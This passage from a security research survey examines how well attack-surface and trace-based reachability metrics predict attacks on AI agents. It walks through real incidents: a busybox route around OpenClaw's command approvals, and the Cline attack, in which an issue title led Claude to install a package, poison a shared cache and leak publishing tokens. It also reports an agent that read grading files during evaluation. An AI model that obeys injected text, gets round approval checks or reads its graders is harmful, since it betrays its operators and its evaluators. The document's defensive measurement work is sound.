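A graph of permitted flows could have included the path only if the analyst knew what the check stored. An analyst who relied on the documented settings would have set the upper bound too low, as with Kimi Code CLI.

Ajar's over-privilege leakage score comes closer to what was needed, because it doesn't depend on past runs. Suppose the user has permanently approved one harmless busybox command, and a tester tries ten other commands the task doesn't need. If the tester runs them directly, OpenClaw asks for approval each time, and the unweighted leakage is 0/10. If the tester runs them through busybox, all ten run without an approval request, and the leakage is 10/10. The score would have revealed the flaw only if the tester had thought to use busybox.

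Version 2026.2.23 fixes this by tying an approval to the program inside busybox. OpenClaw does not rely on the approval when it cannot safely identify that program. In this example, leakage would fall to 0/10 for both ways of writing the commands, and the order fraction for the ordinary run would stay at 1/1.

The path was still not fully closed. OSV's *CVE-2026-43530* describes another weakness in how OpenClaw approved busybox and toybox commands, which affected versions from 2026.2.23 until 2026.4.12. Attackers could disguise which of the bundled tools would run. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, the later fix treats both programs as opaque and refuses unsafe uses. OpenClaw had also fixed a similar flaw with other wrapper programs one release before 2026.2.23. A tester who reran the original ten commands after each release would have seen a perfect score in February and might not have looked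 again.

Accounts differ on what the February fix changed. Xu and colleagues, whose method correctly classified this flaw and five others before and after their fixes, report that the patch caused the model to refuse the request. But the advisory describes a change to the approval check, which runs after the model writes the command. If the advisory is right, the patch would have blocked the command even if the model had obeyed the attacker, so a metric based only on the model's output could miss the improvement.

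The standard severity scores for this flaw are also hard to interpret. The GitHub Advisory Database rates it moderate, while OSV's *CVE-2026-22175* (2026) rates it 7.1 out of 10, or high. GitHub's entry lists the attack as low in complexity with no special requirements, although it depends on a user having permanently approved a busybox command. The entry also places the flaw in the 16th percentile of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. The flaw was therefore considered less likely to be exploited than most scored vulnerabilities, though it may still be easy to exploit on a vulnerable installation.

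### Cline: from an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an automated workflow on GitHub in which Anthropic's Claude analysed every new issue, meaning a bug report or request that a user posts. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, who discovered the weakness, describes the attack:

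1. An outsider opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a software package.
2. Claude installs the package, which runs the attacker's code.
3. The code plants altered files in a cache that the repository's workflows share.
4. The nightly release workflow loads these files. The attacker's code then runs there and steals the tokens used to publish Cline.
5. The attacker publishes a new version of Cline with a stolen token.

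Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and got no answer. On 28 January, someone else opened an issue with such a title on Cline's real repository. Bargury found the issue in a public archive of GitHub activity (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). Khan published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong token when it tried to revoke the exposed one, according to its *Post-mortem* (2026).

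On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no stolen user data, so the damage was small compared with what the token allowed. Bargury thinks the release was probably a research demonstration. He is highly confident that the injected issue led to the theft, while Khan considers it the most obvious route but not a certain one.

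A trace metric would have shown nothing on 16 February, the day before the release, because the agent no longer existed. The attacker had already stolen a token, and no measurement of the agent could have revealed that the token still worked.

On 27 January, the day before the injected issue, Claude had eight tools, including the shell, and nothing prevented a stranger's issue title from influencing how it used them, so the availability fraction was 100%. An analyst could have worked this out without any traces, because the workflow's configuration was in a public repository.

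The other rules depend on how the analyst labels the title. Suppose that in an ordinary run Claude produces two privileged effects, using the shell to search for similar issues and then to post a comment. The workflow pasted the title into the operator's prompt, so software that marks only tool results as untrusted would treat the title as trusted. The search results would then be the first untrusted input, so only the comment would count and the order fraction would be 1/2. If the title is correctly labelled as untrusted, both effects count and the order fraction is 2/2. The influence fraction is also 2/2, because the title determines both what Claude searches for and what it writes.

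If the stated harm is that a stranger's code runs, the harm fraction would be 0/2 even with the right label. In this run, the title supplies only search terms and the content of a comment. The dangerous call is the one that installs a package, and Claude would have no reason to make it when sorting an ordinary issue.

The trust label may have affected the model as well as the metric. The workflow used Claude Opus 4.5, which Gray Swan's attackers had hijacked with a single attempt in only 4.7% of cases. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude ran the injected command every time. Khan doesn't say how many tests he ran, and his attacks differed from Gray Swan's. Still, one plausible reason for the difference is that the model treated the title as part of its operator's instructions. A low success rate for attacks in tool results is weak evidence of how well a model resists attacks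 in text that the operator's software pastes into the prompt.

Even an analyst who noticed the shell could have underestimated its importance, because the workflow ran in a temporary environment and could read the code but not change it. On Ajar's scale, a command confined to such an environment might have a weight of 1. But the workflow shared a cache with the release workflow, and publishing software to other people's computers would have a weight of 27. The agent's trace did not include this connection. To find it, the analyst would have needed a graph of the whole release system that showed that GitHub lets any workflow in a repository use the cache, even one not set up to do so.

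Cline removed the workflow on 9 February, which eliminated the agent's privileged effects and left no fraction to compute. It also stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, which cut the connection at another point. After the unauthorised release, it replaced its long-lived publishing tokens with credentials tied to specific workflow runs. This last change addresses the direct cause of the release but would not affect any metric computed from the triage agent's traces.

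Time-to-contain also depends on which event the analyst measures from. It is about eight hours from the unauthorised release and almost 21 days from the injected issue.

### Why incidents give no false-alarm rate

One detailed case is enough to prove that a metric has a particular gap, such as the missing sink in EchoLeak, the wrong trust label in Cline or the untested path in OpenClaw. Wrong trust labels have also cost people money. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an attacker sent a Morse code message on X and tricked two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring tokens worth $150,000–$200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how public text came to authorize spending from a wallet.

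A list of incidents contains only agents where something went wrong. It can show that a metric missed some incidents, but not how often the metric flags agents that never have one. Suppose three agents involved in incidents all had an availability fraction of 100%. If 90% of all agents have that score, three agents chosen at random would all have it 73% of the time, so the metric could have "predicted" all three incidents without being any better than chance.

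Looking at agents without incidents doesn't fully solve the problem, because many exposed agents have never been attacked. Cline's workflow ran for 38 days before the injected issue appeared. A study that ended on 27 January would have counted the workflow's score of 100% as a false alarm, although the agent was just as vulnerable that day as the next.

An incident also has to be noticed before it can be recorded. A security company's monitoring system flagged the public, unauthorised version of Cline 14 minutes after publication, according to a report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026). An attack like EchoLeak could have left the employee with an ordinary-looking answer that did not cite the attacker's email. If hard-to-notice thefts are less likely to be recorded, tests on known incidents will overrate metrics that are better at finding conspicuous ones.

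Vulnerability reports have a different bias, because researchers choose which products to examine. Xu and colleagues cite 512 reported vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a number that partly reflects how many people have looked for them. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-29607* (2026) describes the similar flaw that OpenClaw fixed one release earlier and lists its exploitation status as "none". Such a flaw is relevant to a study of what attackers could do, but counting it as an incident would overstate how often attackers exploit these flaws.

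The choice of model also affects the sample. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce all of OpenClaw's closed prompt-injection vulnerabilities on two models, and only six still worked. They attribute the failures to the models' safety training. The old versions still had the same software paths, so a study limited to working attacks would have left out many agents with reachable paths.

Researchers can search for attacks directly instead of relying on victims to report them. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real malicious websites, a payment scam and a site impersonating a cryptocurrency platform. Such a search can find attacks that have never worked, which incident databases mostly omit. But it can't show how many agents visited the sites and ignored the injected instructions, so researchers can't use it to calculate an attack success rate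 or a reachability metric's false-alarm rate.

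## Correlation studies: whether attack surface predicted vulnerabilities in conventional software

Studies of conventional software can show how often an attack-surface metric raises a false alarm, because they score every part of a program, including the many parts with no known vulnerability. A list of incidents leaves out the agents that nobody attacked, so it can't show this. Researchers have used these studies to test the metrics' predictive validity, which is how well a metric predicts later vulnerabilities, successful attacks or incidents. They mostly found the association they expected, but they usually compared the metric with vulnerabilities that were already known, and few looked at real attacks.

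### Methods, channels and data

Manadhata and Wing designed the metric in *An Attack Surface Metric* to compare similar programs, such as two mail servers. It covers three kinds of resource that an attacker can use to put data into a program or get data out: methods, channels and data items. Methods are the functions that receive data from outside the program or send data out. Channels are connections, such as network sockets. Data items, such as files, persist between runs, and both the program and an attacker can read or write them.

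Each resource has a weight, which is the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of getting access to it. The attack surface is then three sums:

$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} \frac{d(m)}{e(m)},\ \ \sum_{c \in C} \frac{d(c)}{e(c)},\ \ \sum_{i \in I} \frac{d(i)}{e(i)} \right\rangle$$

$M$, $C$ and $I$ are the sets of methods, channels and data items, $d$ is the damage potential and $e$ is the effort. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) assigns a damage potential of 5 to a method that runs as root, the account with full control of a Unix computer. If anyone can call the method without logging in, the effort is 1 and the weight is 5/1, or 5. If the caller has to log in, the effort is 3 and the weight is 5/3, or about 1.7. The sums stay separate so that an administrator concerned mainly about stolen files can look at the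 data items alone.

Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, proved a theorem about the sets themselves, without the weights. They call program A's surface larger than program B's if A has every method, channel and data item on B's surface and at least one more. For the same attacker and environment, and with everything else equal, it follows that

$$\mathrm{attacks}(A) \supset \mathrm{attacks}(B)$$

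Every potential attack on B is then also a potential attack on A, because A has all of B's resources and can do anything B can do. A also has at least one more potential attack, because its extra resource allows at least one sequence of actions that B can't perform.

This doesn't imply more successful attacks, because a potential attack is any run in which data enters or leaves the program. Someone who logs in and reads their own mail has carried out one. Success also requires a flaw. If $p(m)$ is the probability that method $m$ has an exploitable vulnerability, the risk from methods is

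$$\sum_{m \in M} p(m)\,\frac{d(m)}{e(m)}$$

Manadhata and colleagues set every $p(m)$ to 1, because vulnerabilities are hard to predict and any method might have one. This is cautious, but it removes the quantity that determines whether an attack works. If none of A's extra methods has a vulnerability, A has more potential attacks than B but no more successful ones.

The theorem also applies to few real choices, because each of two competing programs usually has something the other lacks. The weighted sums can rank any two programs along one dimension, but the ranking is sometimes implausible. In the paper's example, a system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 has a larger measurement than one with a single entry point of weight 999, even though the first is intuitively more secure. The researchers expect such extreme cases to be rare among similar programs.

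### Two FTP servers, 20 administrators and 110 bulletins

The most direct test of the metric is *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, by Manadhata, Wing and colleagues. They measured the attack surfaces of two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2, then counted how often each version appeared in three collections of vulnerability reports.

| | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|
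| Surface: methods | 322.0 | 392.3 |
| Surface: channels | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Surface: data items | 18.9 | 17.6 |
| Reports: CERT | 0 | 1 |
| Reports: MITRE | 2 | 4 |
| Reports: SecurityFocus | 3 | 7 |

The attack surface figures here are calculated from the published counts and weights. The paper's totals for ProFTPD differ slightly, but the rankings are the same.

Wu-FTPD has the larger surface for methods and more reports in every collection, as the researchers expected. They tested only the methods, reasoning that an attacker has to call a vulnerable method to exploit it. A prediction based on the data items would have been wrong.

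Comparing two programs tests only one ranking, which would be right half the time by chance. The numbers of reports are also small. If each of the ten SecurityFocus reports had been equally likely to concern either program, Wu-FTPD would have had seven or more of them 17% of the time. The three collections probably list some of the same flaws, so they aren't three independent tests. The counts also depend on how many people looked for flaws in each program.

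The ranking also depends on the weights. Manadhata and colleagues varied the gaps between the values for different privileges and access rights while keeping their order. ProFTPD scores lower than Wu-FTPD with one set of values (349.7 versus 444.6) but higher with another (1,785.3 versus 1,672.1). With the second set, the same vulnerability reports would count against the metric. The ranking of two mail servers was much more stable because one had far more entry and exit points than the other.

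The same report describes two other kinds of validation. One was a survey of 20 experienced Linux administrators. Of these, 95% agreed that methods and channels belong in the metric, and 85% agreed that data items do. 70% agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely an attacker is to use a resource, while 20% disagreed. Only 45% agreed that a channel's protocol indicates its damage potential, and 45% agreed that a data item's type does, so neither result was conclusive. The survey shows that the metric matches what practitioners believe, which is a much weaker test than comparing it with attacks.

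The other was a statistical analysis of 110 Microsoft security bulletins published between January 2004 and February 2006. Many bulletins covered several vulnerabilities or gave different ratings for different versions of Windows, so they yielded 202 observations. All 202 mentioned a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. The researchers tested whether the methods' privileges and access rights explained Microsoft's severity ratings. Higher privileges went with higher severity (coefficient 0.948, standard error 0.236), and stricter access requirements went with lower severity (−0.584, standard error 0.110).

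These coefficients are clearly different from zero, but the test is partly circular. Microsoft bases its ratings on an attack's impact and difficulty, which are roughly what privilege and access rights are supposed to measure. Every observation was also a known vulnerability, so the analysis can't show whether methods with high weights are more likely to be vulnerable than methods with low ones.

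Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the steps of their method but not particular measurements, and they leave a comparison with real attacks to future work. They do give a persuasive anecdote about the Sasser worm, which exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and XP. Microsoft had restricted this interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version. The smaller surface stopped this attack by blocking a specific path, which could happen even if the total score predicted nothing.

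### Crash traces as an attack surface

The closest precedent for a metric based on agents' traces is a 2015 study by Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*. When software crashes, the system can save a stack trace, which lists the functions active at the time and the order in which they called each other. The researchers reasoned that if a user's activity can crash a piece of code, an attacker can probably reach it too. They collected stack traces from Windows 8 crashes, removed those caused by faulty hardware, and counted every binary (a compiled program file) in the remaining traces as part of the attack surface. They then checked what share of the known vulnerabilities those binaries contained.

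| Source of the crashes | Share of binaries | Share of known vulnerabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applications | 40.2% | 66.7% | 1.7 |
| The Windows kernel | 7.1% | 40.6% | 5.7 |
| Fuzzing | 0.9% | 14.9% | 17 |
| Applications and kernel combined | 48.4% | 94.6% | 2.0 |

The combined surface contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities in 48.4% of the binaries. On average, a binary on the surface had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as one outside it. (The 48.4% is slightly more than the two parts add up to, which can't be right for a combined set, so at least one of the published shares must be a little off.)

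Fuzzing, in which testers send a program random or malformed data, identified only 32 binaries, but these had by far the highest concentration of vulnerabilities. The researchers left them out of the combined surface because the other crashes covered the same vulnerabilities. When time is short, a small set of traces from deliberate attacks might be a better guide than a large set from ordinary use, although the fuzzing set missed 85% of the vulnerabilities.

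A more basic problem with the 94.6% is that crashes and known vulnerabilities may both be more common in heavily used code. Such code runs more often and so crashes more often, and security researchers have more reason to examine it. Size could have the same effect. If the binaries on the surface contained 90% of all the code and vulnerabilities were spread evenly through the code, the surface would contain 90% of the vulnerabilities even if crashes were unrelated to security.

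The study doesn't compare the 94.6% with a baseline from an equally large set of binaries chosen by size or usage, as a fair test would. Theisen and colleagues warn that relying on known vulnerabilities may favour code that people already knew to be vulnerable. They also counted vulnerabilities from both before and after the release, so the result is an association rather than a forecast.

Their second experiment did test prediction, using a model based on 29 code metrics, such as size, complexity and how often developers had changed the code. Restricting the model to the attack surface raised the share of vulnerable binaries it found from 7% to 10%, and the share of vulnerable source files from 2% to 5%. Precision stayed at 50% for binaries and rose from 50% to 69% for files. The crash traces therefore helped, but the model still missed 90% of the vulnerable binaries and 95% of the vulnerable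 files.

The attack surface derived from Firefox crash traces was more concentrated, with 8.4% of the files containing 72.1% of the vulnerabilities. A prediction model for Firefox found 80% of the vulnerable files, but only 4% of the files it flagged were vulnerable. That may be good enough for a security team choosing where to look first, but an operator would learn very little from it about whether a particular file was safe.

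### Distance from the surface

Crash traces require a program that many people already use. Munaiah and Meneely point out in *Beyond the Attack Surface* (2016) that such a program may have been vulnerable for a long time before enough crashes accumulate, and that vulnerable code may never crash. They instead used a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Software can generate most of this graph from the source code.

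They tested two metrics. The first, which they call proximity, is the average length of the shortest paths between a function and the places where data enters the program, where it leaves, or where the program makes a dangerous system call. A lower value means that the function is closer. The second, called risky walk, simulates an attacker who tries inputs more or less at random. The attacker usually starts at an entry or exit point, moves from function to function along the calls, and sometimes gives up and starts again. The score of function $f$ is the long-run share of time that the attacker spends there:

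$$r(f) = (1-\alpha)\,v(f) + \alpha \sum_{g} r(g)\,P(g \to f)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the walk continues instead of starting again, $v(f)$ is the probability that a new walk starts at $f$, and $P(g \to f)$ is the probability that the attacker moves from $g$ to $f$. Google's PageRank uses the same equation to rank web pages.

The researchers applied both metrics to 16 releases of FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and seven releases of Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They identified 280 FFmpeg functions and 1,705 Wireshark functions that developers changed after a release to fix a vulnerability.

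Vulnerable functions were closer to the entry points, exit points and dangerous calls in 15 of the 16 FFmpeg releases and all seven Wireshark releases. The difference was mostly medium-sized in FFmpeg and large in Wireshark. Vulnerable functions also had higher risky-walk scores in 13 FFmpeg releases and all the Wireshark ones, but the difference was mostly small. When the researchers analyzed whole files rather than individual functions, the differences were mostly small for proximity and large for risky walk.

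These associations were too weak to identify individual vulnerable functions reliably. The table compares a model that used size and the number of calls with one that used the new metrics.

| Program | Model | Precision | Share of vulnerable functions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | Size and calls | 1.1% | 72.0% |
| FFmpeg | New metrics | 1.6% | 54.9% |
| Wireshark | Size and calls | 2.5% | 52.6% |
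| Wireshark | New metrics | 3.3% | 59.9% |

In FFmpeg, a developer who followed the new model's warnings would check about 64 functions for each vulnerable one found, compared with 88 for the simpler model, but would miss more of the vulnerable functions. Only 0.67% of FFmpeg's functions had needed a vulnerability fix, so low precision was almost inevitable. In Wireshark, the new metrics reduced both the number of functions to check for each vulnerable one found and the number of vulnerable functions missed.

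Size and connections also explain part of the effect. Functions that call many others tend to be closer to everything, including entry points (the number of calls had a correlation of about −0.65 with the proximity metrics). The three versions of proximity were almost interchangeable, with correlations of at least 0.97. The risky-walk metric also gave extra weight to functions with past vulnerabilities, so it didn't measure structure alone. Removing that weight made the models slightly worse, but they still did better than the simpler model on a measure that combines precision and recall.

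### What attackers used

All these studies compare attack surface with vulnerabilities, but most vulnerabilities never harm anyone. Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*, used almost 300 million reports from security software on more than six million computers to see which vulnerabilities attackers had tried to exploit. Attackers had exploited at most 35% of the disclosed vulnerabilities in any product studied. Nayak and colleagues therefore propose measuring the exercised attack surface, the part that real attacks have used. This surface tended to shrink with newer releases of a product.

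Attacks are also concentrated on a small share of vulnerabilities. In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, Allodi examined 75.7 million attacks on 374 exploited vulnerabilities between 2009 and 2012. Fewer than 10% of them generally accounted for more than 90% of the attacks, and for some software 5% accounted for about 95%. USENIX's *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites an estimate that attackers exploit about 15% of all disclosed vulnerabilities. A count that weights every opening equally will therefore include many that attackers ignore.

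However, the exercised surface has the opposite weakness. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, warn that it may suit analysing past incidents but not forecasting, because attackers may later use a part of the surface they have not yet used. In the terms used for agents, it is a lower bound, since the office assistant's shell would be missing from it until the first attack through the shell.

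Pendleton and colleagues also note that reducing the full attack surface doesn't always improve security, since removing security software would also reduce the surface. Similarly, if the operator gave the office assistant a tool that looks up the registered owner of a bank account, the tool would enlarge the surface by adding a source of outside data. But it might also have revealed that the account in supplier B's email belonged to someone else.

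The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a model trained on recorded exploitation to estimate how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited within 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that runs EPSS, tested version 3 using its scores for 139,473 vulnerabilities on 1 October 2023. FIRST's data included attempts to exploit 3,852 of them over the following 30 days. The table compares EPSS with CVSS, the standard severity score, which runs from 0 to 10.

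| Rule | Vulnerabilities flagged | Flagged and exploited | Precision | Share of exploited vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% | 82.2% |

These figures describe an older model, which FIRST replaced with version 4 in March 2025. The test is still much stronger than the comparison of two FTP servers because the scores came before the outcomes, the sample included vulnerabilities that nobody exploited, and the outcome was recorded exploitation rather than expert opinion. Selecting vulnerabilities by severity score caught more of the exploited ones, but only because it flagged more than half of the list.

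Unlike a surface metric, EPSS can use evidence about attackers, such as published exploit code, and it has the easier task of ranking vulnerabilities that someone has already found. But this means it can't score an agent's undiscovered weaknesses. A published flaw in an agent's software can have an EPSS score, as the OpenClaw flaw did, but a supplier's ability to mislead one company's office assistant wouldn't normally be in the catalogue of published vulnerabilities.

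### What carries over to agents

The theorem about potential attacks applies to agents in a limited sense. If an operator adds a shell to the office assistant, every earlier sequence of tool calls remains possible and new ones become possible. But the condition "everything else being equal" is harder to meet, because a new tool also changes the model's input and its options. In the experiment with counterfeit programs, seven models ran the counterfeit only when they had no safe alternative, so having more options led to less harm.

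Setting every probability of exploitation to 1 is also a worse approximation for agents than for conventional programs, because an operator can change an agent's probability by switching models, while a program's changes when developers change its code. In the tests on tool servers, one chain of tools usually leaked the file with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5 resisted every attack through it. A metric that counts only tools and permissions would give both the same score.

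The Windows result gives some reason to expect that agents' traces will show where to look for vulnerabilities. An agent's trace can be more informative than a crash trace because it can record each call's arguments and where they came from. A crash trace shows only that some code ran, which was weak evidence of an attacker's influence in TrustProbe's experiments. Usage will probably confound the results for agents too, since the most-used tools will appear in the most traces and attract the most testers.

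The 94.6% figure doesn't carry over to agents. Windows 8 is fixed code that many people run, so a crash trace is good evidence that a path exists in that version. An agent may take a path in one run and not in the next, even with identical inputs. If an email leads the office assistant to call the shell in 1% of runs, an analyst needs 299 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so a company with a few dozen traces could easily miss it.

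Frequent model updates also make old traces less useful. According to USENIX, attackers may use the same conventional exploit for two or three years before widely replacing it. A model may not stay in service that long, and its successor can be easier to attack, as when adaptive jailbreaks worked more often on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. The tools and permissions may stay the same when the model changes, so figures based on them should go out of date more slowly than figures based on what the model did. Any study of agents would need to record the model version with each score and outcome.

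The evidence on distance from entry points is the least useful for agents. FFmpeg and Wireshark have thousands of functions at different distances, averaging about four calls in each program. In the office assistant's graph, every tool is two steps from the inbox, so we can't rank them by distance. A longer path matters if the extra step is a check that can refuse the call, but none of these studies measured that.

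Attacks may concentrate on a few vulnerabilities partly because exploits are expensive. Dumitraș (2014), a co-author of the study of exercised surfaces, reports that in 2013 the developer of a criminal toolkit advertised a budget of $100,000 for buying exploits of unknown flaws. An attacker who wants to mislead an AI office assistant may only have to write an email, and can easily write a different one for each target. Attacks on agents could therefore be spread over many more paths, and a metric based on past attacks would then miss more future attacks. However, a text that works on one popular model may work on thousands of agents.

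## Validation: how a trace metric for agents could be tested

No published study seems to have scored a set of agents with a trace metric and then checked the scores against later attacks, disclosed vulnerabilities or incidents. The closest is *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026), which tests whether distances in a trace are associated with the success of an attack in the same run.

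They planted instructions in long office tasks and measured two distances from the planted text to each later sensitive action, such as sending an email. Sequence distance, $D_T$, is the number of steps between them in the log. Influence distance, $D_I$, allows shortcuts through recorded links. If the agent saves a note at step 6 and reads it back at step 24, the two steps are neighbours. The gap, $G = D_T - D_I$, is how much closer the text is than the step count suggests. For 274 pairs of text and action from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, they estimated

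$$\log \frac{P(\text{success})}{1 - P(\text{success})} = c - 0.110\, D_T + 0.066\, G$$

where $c$ depends on the type of attack and the model. The coefficient of $G$ is not significant (p = 0.088), and its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.14. A gap of ten steps could therefore go with slightly lower odds of success or with odds four times as high.

The step count was significant, and each extra step was associated with about 10% lower odds of a successful attack, but success may cause the lower step count rather than result from it. In half of the attack types, a successful attack produces a sensitive action right after the planted text, which reduces the count. Hossain and Haldar measured every eligible pair whether or not the attack worked, which prevents cherry-picking but doesn't remove this problem.

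The median influence distance was 14 for each of three models, but attacks succeeded in 68.9% of runs with GPT-4o, 1.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Getting the same number twice

Before testing whether a metric predicts anything, an analyst should check its reliability, meaning whether the same agent gets the same score on repeated measurements. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) had agents do 77 tasks three times each and compared the programs, files and internet hosts they used. They scored similarity from 0 (no resources in common) to 1 (the same resources in the same proportions). With GPT-5.6 Terra, the similarity between runs of the same task averaged only 0.60.

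In one task, the agent had to find fabricated citations. All three runs with another model passed every test, but one of them used three sources of outside text that the others did not: Bing, DuckDuckGo and a database.

A reachable-effect fraction from one run of one task is likely to be noisy, even if the average over many tasks is stable. *AgentLens* (2026) found this pattern in a coding agent's test results. When the test was repeated five times, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

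*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this noise with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between tasks. An analyst who wants to compare agents needs the share that comes from differences between agents on the same tasks. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between agents and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between runs of one agent, the reliability of an average over $k$ runs is

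$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k}$$

Suppose the influence fraction has a standard deviation of 0.15 between agents and 0.10 between runs of the same agent. The reliability is then 0.69 for a single run and 0.92 for the average of five runs.

Some of the variation comes from outside the agent. If the mail server is down, the office assistant reads no emails and its influence fraction is zero. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a crashed test environment or an account that ran out of credit. The analyst should set the exclusion rule before seeing the scores, since otherwise it is easy to drop inconvenient runs.

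State carried over between runs is harder to notice. If the assistant saves supplier B's account number to memory in one run and pays that account in the next, the second trace contains a payment but no email. Resetting the memory between runs makes them comparable, but it also removes a path that attackers can use. An agent that keeps its memory in real use therefore needs a second test with sequences of linked sessions.

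A metric computed from a log that always omits the same events is repeatable but wrong. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, an agent runs a script that came with an add-on. The agent's own log contains one successful command, but the operating system's records show that the script opened a private login key and connected to an outside server. AgentSpy captures such records for every program the agent starts, with no significant slowdown. However, a payment might appear in these records only as a connection to the payment service.

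Information can also leak from the grader to the agent. Bühler and colleagues found that, among the tasks where all three runs passed, the agent had read the grading files in 7% of cases. Information can leak to the grader too, because a language model that grades a trace reads the attacker's text in it. If one model decides both which effects are reachable and which attacks succeeded, its mistakes can create a correlation between the metric and the outcome.

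### A test harness and a replayable scorer

Dehghantanha and Homayoun outline a harness that addresses several of these problems. It records the agent's version, settings and tools, varies the random seeds, runs each scenario several times, and clears the agent's state and caches between trials. It also keeps the scoring prompts separate from the prompts that drive the agent. Where possible, fixed checks on tool requests, changed files and network records determine the result, and people review 10–20% of the labels.

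The bootstrap gives confidence intervals by drawing many random samples from the test results, with replacement, and recalculating the metric for each. The samples should be drawn by whole scenario rather than by single run, because repeated runs of one scenario tend to give similar results.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also suggest blocking a new version of an agent if its unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack. The 100 trials per type in their example are too few to apply this rule reliably. If the true rate is 10% both before and after an update, the rule would block the new version by chance more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 12%, a tester would need about 3,800 trials of each version.

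Clean results have similar limits. An agent with a 1% violation rate has about a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of completing 300 independent runs without a violation, so 300 clean runs rule out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant that pays 1,000 invoices a day could make ten bad payments a day. If the 300 runs are 30 repeats of each of ten scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent tests, which would allow a rate of up to 26% even if all ten were clean.

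*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the variation that comes from the scorer. The tool converts logs from five agent frameworks into one format, matches each tool request with its result, and builds a graph of the recorded links. It then applies a policy written before the run. It uses no language model, so anyone with the same trace, policy and software version gets the same diagnosis.

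Ying and colleagues tested AgentTriage on 120 cases that two people had labelled independently, with a third settling disagreements. AgentTriage got the whole diagnosis and its supporting evidence right in 85.8% of cases, compared with 68.3% for a language model with the same inputs and output format. The two people had disagreed on at least one field in 17.5% of the cases they labelled, so some of AgentTriage's errors may be on cases that are also hard for people.

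Ying and colleagues warn that replaying a diagnosis cannot recover events that the log never captured. When required evidence is missing, AgentTriage abstains. In one example, a user asks an agent to write specific text to a file, and the same text appears in the tool call. The log does not record where the argument came from, so AgentTriage leaves the link between the request and the argument unverified.

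A reachability metric could also report a range in such cases. If the log of the office run did not show where the account number in step 7 came from, the influence fraction would be between 2/5 and 3/5.

### Removing a permission

A good test of validity is to change one permission and nothing else. If the metric measures something relevant to security, removing a dangerous permission should lower both the metric and the success rate of independent attackers.

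*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. (It is unrelated to the PRISM that labels how input survives a model call.) This PRISM removes tools that a type of task does not need, which it identifies by taking tools away in a simulated environment and checking whether the agent can still finish. Its metric is the blast radius, the share of high-risk tools that an attacker can reach from the worst single entry tool. One tool leads to another if its output can serve as the other's input.

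| Permissions | Tools available, average | Blast radius | Injection cases with a high-risk action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 45.7 | 100% | 58.2% |
| Progent | 14.0 | 33.8% | 20.5% |
| PRISM | 9.9 | 15.9% | 6.1% |

The last two columns fall almost in proportion to each other. Multiplying 58.2% by the blast radius would predict 19.7% for Progent and 9.3% for PRISM. Task completion fell only slightly, from 79.4% with all tools to 78.2% with PRISM.

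This is the best evidence so far that lowering a reachability metric can coincide with fewer successful attacks, but it has several weaknesses. The attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones, not adapted to the new permissions. The blast radius is an average over three benchmarks, while the attack results come from AgentDojo alone. The measured outcome was any high-risk action, which becomes rarer almost automatically when the agent has fewer high-risk tools. A stricter test would let attackers study the agent with its reduced permissions and count a specific harm, such as money sent to the wrong account.

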